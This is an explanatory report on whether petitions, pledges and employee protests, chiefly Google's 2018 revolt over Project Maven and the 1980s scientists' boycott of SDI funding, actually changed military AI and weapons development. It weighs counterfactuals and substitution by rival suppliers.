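# Did Pledges, Petitions and Employee Protests Change Military AI Development?

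## What did the petition, the pledge and the campaign ask for?

Since 2013, human rights groups, AI researchers and technology workers have tried to limit how armed forces use artificial intelligence. Some lobbied governments for a treaty. Others petitioned their employers, signed public pledges or pressed companies to write down what they would refuse to build. In the best-known episode, several thousand Google employees objected in 2018 to the company's part in Project Maven. The Pentagon (the US defence department, also called the Department of War since 2025) had set up the programme in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage.

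The weapons the treaty campaigners wanted to ban differed from the software the Google employees wanted to drop, so it is a mistake to group all of these demands under "killer robots".

### Autonomous weapons and targeting support systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents call it a "lethal autonomous weapons system", or LAWS, and critics call it a "killer robot". One example is an aerial drone that selects and fires at targets at sea. After a person decides to launch it, no one chooses the particular target it hits. The drone is among the US projects in Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, which Kraus reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026).

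A targeting support system is software that finds or ranks possible targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. One example is the Maven Smart System, a platform that the US data company Palantir built for Project Maven. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find possible Russian targets. The corps sent these to Ukraine's forces as "points of interest", often with an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location, and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire. On its busiest day the corps sent 267 points of interest.

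Diplomats have argued for years about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the positions states took in the 2025 talks. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because they worried that a looser definition would include guided missiles. Most other states thought that "select" already includes "identify". A few, among them China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on the word "lethal", which most states would have dropped. In September 2026 the 128 countries in the talks agreed on a defining text, but its wording was not yet public when Geo News published *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because every definition discussed in 2025 required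 the weapon itself to engage the target, and software that puts a box around a truck on an analyst's screen does not do that.

In 2018, Project Maven's algorithms labelled objects in drone video, and people decided what to do about them. The special operations troops who first received the software, in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. By Kraus's account, more than half of its early detections were wrong. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The employees replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. Both statements were reasonable, since Greene was describing the current product and the employees were describing what such a product could lead to.

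Later events give the employees' point some weight. One officer who used Maven described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its support for Ukraine, came to regard Maven as a weapons system and expected all such work to be automated eventually. If a person spends only a second or two on each target, there is little difference between targeting support and an autonomous weapon. In 2018 the difference was still large enough to matter in practice, because a treaty banning autonomous weapons would not have covered Project Maven. Nor would Google's departure from Maven have brought the treaty campaigners any closer to a ban.

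### Four efforts, four sets of demands

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the oldest of the four. It is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012, according to Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020), and launched in London on 23 April 2013. Before the launch, Human Rights Watch, its first coordinator, had argued for a ban in a 50-page report, "Losing Humanity", which Common Dreams' *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012) summarised. In its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the Campaign demanded that governments agree to an international treaty against the development, production and use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It wanted a pre-emptive ban because these were future weapons. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013) said the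 principle was that a human should always be "in-the-loop" for decisions on the battlefield. Project Maven would have met that standard because it had human analysts. By November 2013, only months after the launch, 117 states had agreed to hold a first meeting of experts on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

In spring 2018, Google employees addressed a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April. The full text, reprinted in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, ends by asking Google to cancel the project immediately and to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". The second request covered a much broader range of technology than anything the Campaign wanted, because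 it included military technology under human control, but it applied to only one company. The signatories knew that Microsoft and Amazon were also on the project, but argued that this made the work no less risky for Google's brand, recruitment and public trust. They did not claim that the Pentagon would have to stop if Google did, and Pichai could cancel only Google's share.

That summer the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), hereafter the 2018 pledge. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced the pledge on 18 July at an AI conference in Stockholm. The signatories, both companies and individuals, promised neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against them. The launch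 announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), listed exclusions from the term, including drones under human control and autonomous systems that merely defend against other weapons. An engineer who signed the 2018 pledge could therefore go back to labelling drone footage for Maven without breaking it.

Corporate AI principles are a company's published statement of what it will and will not do with AI. They differ from the petition, the pledge and the campaign because the company that writes them is also the only party they restrain. Such principles were already popular. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counts more than a dozen sets from various groups after several thousand researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference. The most relevant set here is Google's, published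 on 7 June 2018, two months after the petition. It ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to cause "or directly facilitate" injury to people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It expressly left open work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google thus banned weapons rather than all the warfare technology that employees had asked it to ban. Software that helps an analyst find a target falls somewhere between the two, and it is debatable whether such software "directly" facilitates injury.

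### How pressure could reach a weapon

The petition, the pledge and the campaign could change what AI an army gets in three ways: a supplier could refuse the work, the military could change its own rules, or states could agree on international law.

The petition and the AI principles both relied on suppliers refusing work. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that the company would "not pursue certain types of government contracts". Belfield argues that employees can get a company to turn down money because they have bargaining power. AI specialists were so scarce that people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and the products needed constant upkeep, so losing engineers would do a firm considerable harm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made the same point when he advised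 researchers to "vote with their feet". Bargaining power explains how employees can influence their employer, but not how they can influence the Pentagon, which may find another firm. The share of refused work that another supplier takes up is called substitution. If it is close to total, the refusal changes little except who does the work.

A supplier can also agree to sell its product but limit what customers may do with it through an acceptable use policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on such limits in 2026 when it resisted the Pentagon's push to widen the models' military uses.

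A rule set by the buyer avoids the substitution problem because it applies to every supplier. The Pentagon already had such a rule when the Campaign launched. Directive 3000.09, from November 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous weapons. But the buyer can also rewrite its rules without other countries' agreement. None of the four efforts mainly targeted the Pentagon's purchasing rules, so any effect on those rules would have to be indirect, for instance through politicians who noticed the controversy or officials who worried about losing suppliers.

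International law is the most durable of the three routes and the hardest to secure. A treaty binds only the governments that join it, and those with the most to give up have the least reason to join. The Campaign relied almost entirely on this route. The organisers of the 2018 pledge tried to use two routes at once. Conn explains that the signatories hoped their own refusal would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement.

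### How the Pentagon buys software

How much a company's refusal disrupts a military programme depends partly on whether the company is the prime contractor or a subcontractor. The Pentagon signs with a prime contractor, which is responsible to the government for the whole job and hires subcontractors for parts of it. The Pentagon usually has no contract of its own with the subcontractors. If one of them withdraws, the prime contractor has to get the work done another way, normally by hiring another company, and the programme continues. Replacing a prime contractor takes longer because the Pentagon has to award the work again.

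The Pentagon often adopts new software after a small trial. Before Project Maven existed, a colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who would run it, paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who approved Maven in April 2017. Palantir's platform also began as a prototype, when the company's business with the Pentagon seemed to be winding down.

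A supplier can decline to renew a fixed-term contract without breaking any promise, but if it leaves before the term ends, it can face a claim for damages. This makes the petition's word "immediately" more demanding than it looks. Google declined to renew its Maven contract but did not cancel it, and the contract ran into 2019. The military does not necessarily lose anything when a contract ends, since it can keep using software already delivered if another firm is able to maintain it.

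### Geneva and New York

The treaty campaigners have had to work in two UN forums with opposite strengths. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which meets in Geneva, is a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties can add a new protocol that legally binds the states that accept it. Since 2017 the parties have left the discussion of autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of state delegations despite its name. In 2025 the group met for ten days and went line by line through a draft that its Dutch chair kept updating. Its task was to formulate the elements of an "instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding.

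The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, this is why many major military states want the subject to stay there.

The General Assembly in New York includes every UN member. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn by majority, so no single state can block one. The Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Stop Killer Robots reported the 2026 vote in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But these resolutions don't bind states, and the First Committee can't decide whether the expert group in Geneva continues. One government can still block a treaty in Geneva, even if a large majority votes for it in New York.

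States that want a ban can bypass both forums by negotiating a treaty among themselves outside the UN, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) did. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that some observers and former military officers were suggesting something similar for autonomous weapons after the CCW's November 2026 conference ended in a compromise.

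### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2012 | Human Rights Watch publishes "Losing Humanity" and calls for a pre-emptive ban | Common Dreams |
| 23 April 2013 | The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches in London | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| November 2013 | CCW states agree to hold a first experts' meeting on autonomous weapons | Human Rights Watch |
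| April 2017 | Robert Work approves Project Maven | Kraus |
| April 2018 | The Google employees' petition against Maven becomes public | Global News |
| 7 June 2018 | Google publishes its AI principles and rules out weapons | Greene |
| 18 July 2018 | The Future of Life Institute announces the 2018 pledge in Stockholm | Conn |
| February 2025 | Google drops its commitment not to use AI for weapons | Kraus |
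| Early 2026 | Anthropic resists wider Pentagon use of its models, and other companies accept it | Kraus |
| 5 September 2026 | The 128 countries in the Geneva talks agree on a text defining autonomous weapons | Geo News |
| 21 November 2026 | CCW states agree to develop new rules within two years, binding or not | Farge |

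## How can we tell whether a protest changed anything?

Google's employees petitioned against Project Maven in April 2018, and in June the company published principles that ruled out weapons. The petition may well have produced the principles, but the dates can't prove it, since Google might have written something similar anyway. Judging the petition's effect means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the protest. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so the evidence is always indirect.

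### Four tests

The easiest test is whether the change came after the protest. If a company had already decided to leave a project, a later petition didn't cause it to leave. But a change that came after a protest is only weak evidence that the protest caused it, because companies and governments often change their plans, and some of those changes will follow a petition by chance.

One test is whether documents or insiders link the protest to the decision. An internal email in which an executive says the company dropped a contract because staff were angry would be strong evidence. Press releases are much weaker evidence, because a company that gave in to its employees may prefer to credit its own values, and organisers like to claim victories.

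Persistence is how long the change lasted. Google's commitment not to use AI for weapons was in place from June 2018 until February 2025. Whether that was long enough to count as a change depends on what the armed forces would have built with Google's help during that time.

The last test is substitution, or how much of the refused work another supplier took up. A company may permanently stop the work because its employees protested, while the army buys the same software elsewhere.

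### An invented example of substitution

Suppose a supplier that does 10 units of military work a year quits, and a rival starts six months later and does 9 units a year. Over five years, the original supplier would have delivered 50 units, while the rival delivers 40.5 in its four and a half years. The rival therefore replaces 81% of the work, and the military loses 9.5 units. The six-month gap accounts for 5 of those units and the rival's slower pace for the other 4.5.

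In general, if the original supplier delivers q units a year, the rival delivers r, and the gap lasts g years, then over T years:

substituted share = r × (T − g) / (q × T)

The answer depends heavily on T, the number of years counted. The rival has replaced only 45% of the work after one year and 85.5% after ten, and the figure approaches 90% but never reaches it. An activist who counts one year and an official who counts ten could honestly disagree about whether the protest worked.

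The sum also leaves out differences between units. The rival's software might make more mistakes, or fewer if the rival specialises in military work. It might cost more, and the army would then have to find the money, perhaps by cutting another project. The sum leaves out jobs that nobody ever starts, too. The supplier that quit may not bid for the next contract, and other firms may decide that military work isn't worth a dispute with their staff. Officials who dislike the publicity may write new rules that would apply to the rival as well.

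These omissions don't all favour the protesters. If the rival's employees don't object to weapons, the rival may accept follow-on jobs that the original supplier would have refused, and the army could end up with more than it would have had without the protest. Work on real programmes such as Maven also isn't measured in neat units, so we have to use contract dates and values instead.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

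Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, compared 43 disputes over AI systems, including Project Maven. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which gave 296 results, and added cases from press reports and two earlier academic reviews. Filtering and removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped when further cases added nothing new to their categories. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some sources. The method favours well-documented disputes, so the results are not a success rate for protest in general.

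Researchers sorted the outcomes of disputes over AI systems into four levels. At the first, affected individuals might get compensation or have a decision reversed. At the second, the institution might repair or abandon the AI system. At the third, wider policies or services might change. At the fourth, the dispute might produce nothing of substance or remain unresolved. One dispute can have outcomes at several levels.

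Five factors shaped the results:

- whether people could trace a concrete harm to somebody in particular
- whether the protesters had allies and publicity
- what giving in would cost the institution, and whether it had an alternative ready
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a result
- how the protesters framed the problem

A strong factor did not make up for a weak one. When an algorithm downgraded nearly 40% of British A-level grades in 2020, the government gave way within days. Students could see the harm and knew who was responsible, and teachers' own assessments were available as a replacement.

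Maven fits this scheme less well. Its harms were mostly in the future, which Pi and colleagues generally found to be a disadvantage, yet Google announced its exit about three months after the news broke. One explanation is that Google could leave by just letting a contract run out.

A bigger difficulty is what they count as an outcome. They code Maven as a case of "abandonment", along with the A-level algorithm and 14 others. The A-level algorithm was dropped, but Project Maven continued and only Google's part in it ended. Their summary of the case stops with Google's announcement and its AI principles in 2018, and doesn't follow the work to other suppliers. Yet one of the two sources they cite for the statement that protests halted Google's Maven contracts is a 2021 Wired article about Google warming to the Pentagon again. Their coding is reasonable evidence that employees changed Google,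 but not evidence of whether other suppliers took over the work.

They pay more attention to reversals elsewhere and conclude that success is often partial or reversible. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. In 2024 voters weakened the oversight of police surveillance, and a lawsuit alleged that officers had been getting around the ban. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets and still hadn't finished doing so in 2026.

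### Why AI workers had bargaining power

Belfield was writing in early 2020, when Google's retreat from Maven was recent, so the paper is now partly a historical document. It defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. The scarcity of AI specialists was only part of the argument. Belfield took five conditions from labour economics and judged that four of them favoured the workers:

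- Big technology companies sold products that needed constant upkeep, often to a public that could take offence.
- The work required highly skilled people who were hard to replace.
- Demand for those people exceeded supply.
- Many of them were prepared to act together or leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of technology workers in general.

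The structure of bargaining favoured employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they left their jobs.

Belfield expected some of this to erode because more students were entering the field and companies might shift from research to implementation, which needs more common skills. Most students who were starting doctorates then have now finished, so the supply of specialists has grown, though demand may have grown faster. Employees' bargaining position has also worsened in at least one case. Pi and colleagues describe Google and Amazon's 2021 cloud contract with the Israeli government as preventing the companies from halting services because of boycott pressure.

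The change in who does the work fits the theory less well. Belfield illustrated Google's dependence on public goodwill by contrasting it with Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. Palantir later built Maven's main product. Work that one company refuses is likely to go to firms whose staff and customers are least inclined to object, so the bargaining power that made the first company withdraw may not exist at its replacement.

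This also weakens Belfield's suggestion that AI workers are a "veto player", whose agreement the military and the technology industry need in order to work together widely. Employees would have such a veto only if they refused the work at every company capable of doing it.

### The Star Wars boycott

An older refusal campaign is easier to check because records of both the signatures and the funding survive. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. By 1985 the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was recruiting university scientists. That June, two young Cornell physicists, Wright and Gronlund, began circulating a petition among the faculty, as reported in Physics Today. It later merged with a similar one from the University of Illinois. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds",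 according to the American Physical Society.

The pledge spread quickly. In October 1985 it had support on more than 40 campuses, including from a majority of the physics faculty at 12 of them, according to the Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). A news report from that month, *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, said that 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics at Princeton had signed, along with 25 of 42 mathematics faculty. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported that a British version collected 545 signatures from the 1,051 scientists in the departments it reached.

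Those numbers don't measure how much work the programme lost. Some of the best-known signatories, such as the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, were unlikely to have applied for missile-defence money anyway. Other academics were keen to have it. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* reported that the SDI office had received close to 2,000 applications from them by August 1985. Dwight Duston, an official in the office that funded university research, dismissed the opposition as a matter of "two or three universities". He had every reason to play the boycott down, but the applications were real. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes how, even at Cornell, an electrical engineer named J.R. Shealy used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

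Universities were also a small part of the programme. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, breaks down $959 million of 1985 contract money by type of contractor. Universities held 1.9% of it and businesses 83%. If every university had refused and nobody had replaced them, SDI would have lost less than 2% of that work. Funding for the office that brought in academics and small firms grew from $28 million in 1985 to $111 million in 1986, despite the boycott.

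The petition drive was aimed more at influencing Congress than at starving the programme. The Cornell physicist David Mermin argued that Congress would see every application for SDI money as a scientific endorsement. John Kogut, an Illinois physicist who helped to design the drive, told The Christian Science Monitor in 1986 (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*) that he hoped to slow the programme's growth so that Congress would have time to reassess it and scrap it. Judged by that goal, the budget matters more than the contracts. The yearly figures below come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*.

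| Fiscal year | President's request ($bn) | Congress appropriated ($bn) | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |

Congress cut the 1985 request by 22%, before the pledge existed. Funding doubled in 1986 and then grew by only about 14% in 1987, which looks like the slowdown Kogut wanted. Congress made deeper cuts to the requests in 1987 and 1988, which fits the idea that the pledge had some effect, but the cuts then shrank even though the scientists still objected.

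There is little evidence showing how the pledge would have influenced Congress. Congress had other reasons to economise, and Robert Park of the American Physical Society was already speaking of "severe budgetary restraint" in April 1986. The pledge also competed for attention with critical reports, a separate petition from scientists at industrial and government laboratories, and a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. The physicists polled opposed deploying SDI by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. A member of Congress who wanted to follow scientific opinion could have cited the poll to support both trimming SDI and continuing the research.

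The programme lasted well beyond the boycott. By the end of fiscal year 1993 it had cost more than $30 billion, according to GAO (1993). In May 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the defence secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era", renamed the organisation and prioritised defences against shorter-range missiles. The government still requested $3.8 billion for the following year.

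The boycott may have had more effect on the scientific professions. The Scientist's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reported that members of the American Mathematical Society voted that the society would "lend no support to the Star Wars program" and that nobody representing it should seek SDI money, though mathematicians could still apply in their own names. Members also agreed, by two to one, that military funding might skew and harm American mathematics. Calculating how far other researchers replaced the boycotters would miss a change like this.

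## Why did Google leave Project Maven?

There is little evidence of how the scientists' pledge to boycott SDI affected Congress. Google's departure from Project Maven is better documented, because reporters obtained internal emails from 2017 and several people described the meeting at which the company announced it. The staff revolt was probably the main cause, but executives had feared bad publicity before any employee complained, and the contract was small enough that Google would lose little money by giving it up.

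### How Google got the work

In August 2017 Google hosted defence executives to show them what its AI could do, according to Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018). Google won a share of Maven the next month, after what Aileen Black of its defence sales team called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights" in an email included in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

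Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the prime contract. This helped keep Google's role secret. Black told colleagues that nobody could issue a press release without mutual consent, and that the Pentagon would not mention Google without the company's approval.

The Pentagon wanted software that could identify as many as 38 categories of object in drone video. When the work became public, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* reported a Google spokesperson's modest description of the company's contribution. The spokesperson said Google was providing TensorFlow, a set of open-source machine-learning tools, to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

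The internal documents describe a closer collaboration. In October 2017 a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the software and were due to start testing it in June 2018. Google's engineers kept working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, and were considering harder tasks than detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Quartz reported that Google had pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool for a whole city, which would let an analyst click on a building to see everything associated with it, or follow vehicles, people and crowds.

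Google supplied the Pentagon with engineers as well as open-source software. The engineers adapted the software to the Pentagon's footage and analysts, and the Pentagon would lose that help if Google left. Google's modest description of its role implied that leaving would achieve little, because the Pentagon could keep using open-source software without the company.

### From a mailing list to a petition

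Many employees first heard of Maven in late February 2018, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron published the story in Gizmodo about a week later, in March. Greene, Google's cloud chief, defended the project at a staff meeting, and the company later held several debates with speakers on both sides.

Estimates of the petition's signers vary mostly because it stayed open while reporters were counting. The New York Times counted about 3,100 on 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. By mid-May there were nearly 4,000, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). At the start of June, Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000, while a source told Reuters there were more than 4,600. The last two figures date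 from almost the same day, so Bloomberg may have used an older or rounder number.

About a dozen people resigned. Some objected to AI in drone warfare, and some thought executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One told Gizmodo, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google, knowing what I knew." A few June reports, including Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), refer to "dozens" of resignations, but the lower number is more credible because Gizmodo had spoken to several of those leaving and Reuters' source put the total at 13 or more.

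Outside academics supported the employees with an open letter in May. It had more than 90 signatories on the day it appeared, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and more than 700 by 1 June, according to The Intercept. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who helped write it, had testified at the UN about autonomous weapons. The letter repeated the employees' demand that Google leave Maven and also asked the company to support a treaty against autonomous weapons, which campaigners had sought separately. It argued that the technology was "just a short step away" from drones that kill without supervision, as quoted in Entrepreneur.

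Meanwhile, more than 700 employees had joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors. Some were planning a public rally in San Francisco in July, to coincide with a Google conference.

### What was the contract worth?

Executives told staff that Maven was a minor deal. The emails from the previous September gave higher figures.

| Amount | What it covered | Origin of the figure |
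|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Google's contract | Greene at a staff meeting, cited by The Intercept from The New York Times |
| Less than $10 million | Google's work on Maven | What Google told employees, according to a Reuters source |
| $15 million over 18 months | Google's share of the deal | Black's email, in The Intercept |
| $25 million to $30 million | The whole deal | The same email |
| $250 million a year | Budgeted spending as the programme grew | The same email |

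The first three figures are closer than they look. Fifteen million dollars over 18 months is $10 million a year, so Greene may have been giving an approximate annual figure, though this is a guess.

Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected annual revenue, but it could equally mean the Pentagon's spending on all the companies involved. Google was getting between 50% and 60% of the first deal. If it had kept that share of $250 million, it would have earned $125 million to $150 million a year, still more than ten times what it was earning from Maven. The emails therefore undermine the claim that executives saw the project as unimportant.

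Executives also valued Maven for the contracts it might lead to. Black described it as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a ten-year, $10 billion contract. The Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification because of Maven, which Black called "priceless".

### What Greene told the staff

At a staff meeting in April, Greene said that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not take on more work like Maven until it had them. She was sorry that the company had signed the contract without such principles, according to Defense One's sources, whom Fortune (2018) cited. But by Gizmodo's account, the pressure still seemed to have had little effect on Google's position in mid-May.

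On 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Three people told Gizmodo, whose report TOLOnews reproduced, that Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She added that Google had taken on the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively.

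Greene's statement is the best evidence that the protest caused the decision, because she was in charge of the contract and made the connection herself. The account is second-hand, and she was talking to employees the company wanted to calm, so she had some reason to tell them their anger had mattered. But she also had a reason to make the exit look routine, and at the same meeting she reminded staff that "We've always said this was an 18-month contract". Like Gizmodo's sources, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) linked the decision to the protest, reporting that Google was "hoping to head off a rebellion by employees".

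In public Greene was less direct. Her blog post of 7 June acknowledged "calls for Google to cancel" the contract but did not give them as the reason for leaving. The post makes the new policy look like the company's own long-standing idea. Greene wrote that Google had seen the need for principles "at the start of considering the contract", which would mean that it signed the contract despite seeing that need.

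The protesters naturally claimed the victory. "We demonstrated that employees have a voice," organisers wrote in an email that NZ Herald quoted.

Google's later behaviour is more informative. In Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said that the company then cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. If Laura Nolan is right about the motive, managers believed that the organising had worked and wanted to make it harder to repeat.

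### Would Google have left anyway?

The emails make it unlikely that executives had always planned to let the contract run out. The executives expected the programme to grow, wanted the JEDI contract and were discussing new uses for the software. Without the protest, Google would very probably have sought more from Maven, though it might not have won the work.

Google could afford to give in to the petition because Maven brought in little revenue. If Google had already been earning $150 million a year from the project, the same petition might have failed. But low revenue doesn't by itself explain the exit, since Maven was just as small when Google competed for it.

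Google also had a weaker security rating than its rivals, which limited the military contracts it could win. The US government's certification programme for cloud services had rated it "Moderate", while Microsoft and Amazon had products rated "High", according to Engadget's *Google staff reportedly refused to work on government security tool* (2018). Because Google could not compete for the biggest contracts, it had less to gain from a foothold at the Pentagon. Employees were partly responsible for this problem too, because early in 2018 nine cloud engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military work. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). In the Gulf Times version of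 that story, current and former employees called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests.

Google's concern for its brand is a more serious rival explanation. In September 2017, five months before most employees knew about Maven, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, sent colleagues an email that SiliconANGLE later quoted. She wanted good publicity for the partnership as an ordinary cloud deal, but urged them to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", calling the subject "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out eventually and asked whether it would be better to release it "on our terms", but Google never announced the project.

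Google might have left Project Maven because of bad press alone. It had already backed away from military work once, when it bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013 and said it would honour the firm's existing Pentagon contracts but not seek new ones. It did almost exactly the same with Maven, and Fortune's account of the earlier decision doesn't mention a staff revolt.

The timing suggests that the petition was not the only cause. Google announced its decision two months after the petition became public, within days of The New York Times publishing some of the leaked emails and one day after The Intercept published more. The leaks may have been the deciding factor, but they are hard to separate from the employee protest because the emails probably came from people inside Google who opposed the contract. The planned rally would have brought more coverage in July.

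Amazon and Microsoft were both pursuing Pentagon contracts aggressively "without pushback from their employees", according to a New York Times passage quoted in NextDraft's *Armed Force Quit*. This rough comparison fits the view that staff pressure made the difference at Google, but doesn't prove it, because Google had historically avoided most military work and had more of a reputation to lose by starting.

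The revolt could hurt Google through recruitment and morale, so these are not really separate explanations for the decision. Employees who quit, or who told friends not to apply, did the company more harm than Maven's revenue could justify. Fortune reported that in a later, leaked company survey, 74% of staff had confidence in Pichai and his management team, down 18 percentage points from a year before. Maven was only one of several disputes in 2018, so it can't account for the whole fall, and the survey came too late to have influenced the decision in June.

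The evidence suggests that Google would probably have tried to continue with Maven if its employees had stayed quiet. It is much less clear that a petition would have been enough to make Google leave if newspapers had not covered the project, or if Google had been earning a lot of money from it.

### What Google did not concede

Greene refused the petition's demand for immediate cancellation, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". When she announced the exit, about half of the 18-month term remained, and analysts were only due to begin testing that month. The Pentagon therefore got the full term, and Google's algorithms supported military operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, according to Kraus.

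Google also did not promise never to build warfare technology. People who knew about the 1 June announcement differed on how far it went. One said Google was "backing away" from AI work with the military, according to a New York Times story reprinted in Business Standard, while The Intercept's sources said the company had not committed to forgoing other military AI contracts. Google was still pursuing JEDI at the time, and the AI principles it published a week later left room for other military work.

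Google did not fully break with Maven. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff in an email that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. According to The Intercept, that company would do some of the work on Google's basic cloud computing service but would not use its AI services. Walker added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier.

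## What happened to Project Maven after Google left?

The unnamed company that Walker said would take over Google's work was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up. Kraus writes that after the contract ended in 2019, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Kraus doesn't name the company, but The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition* (2020) reported that Apple had just bought Xnor.ai and ended its part in Maven. AppleInsider's *Apple nixed Xnor.ai's involvement in Pentagon's Project Maven following acquisition* put the reported price at $200 million. The dates fit, but it is an inference that Walker meant the same company.

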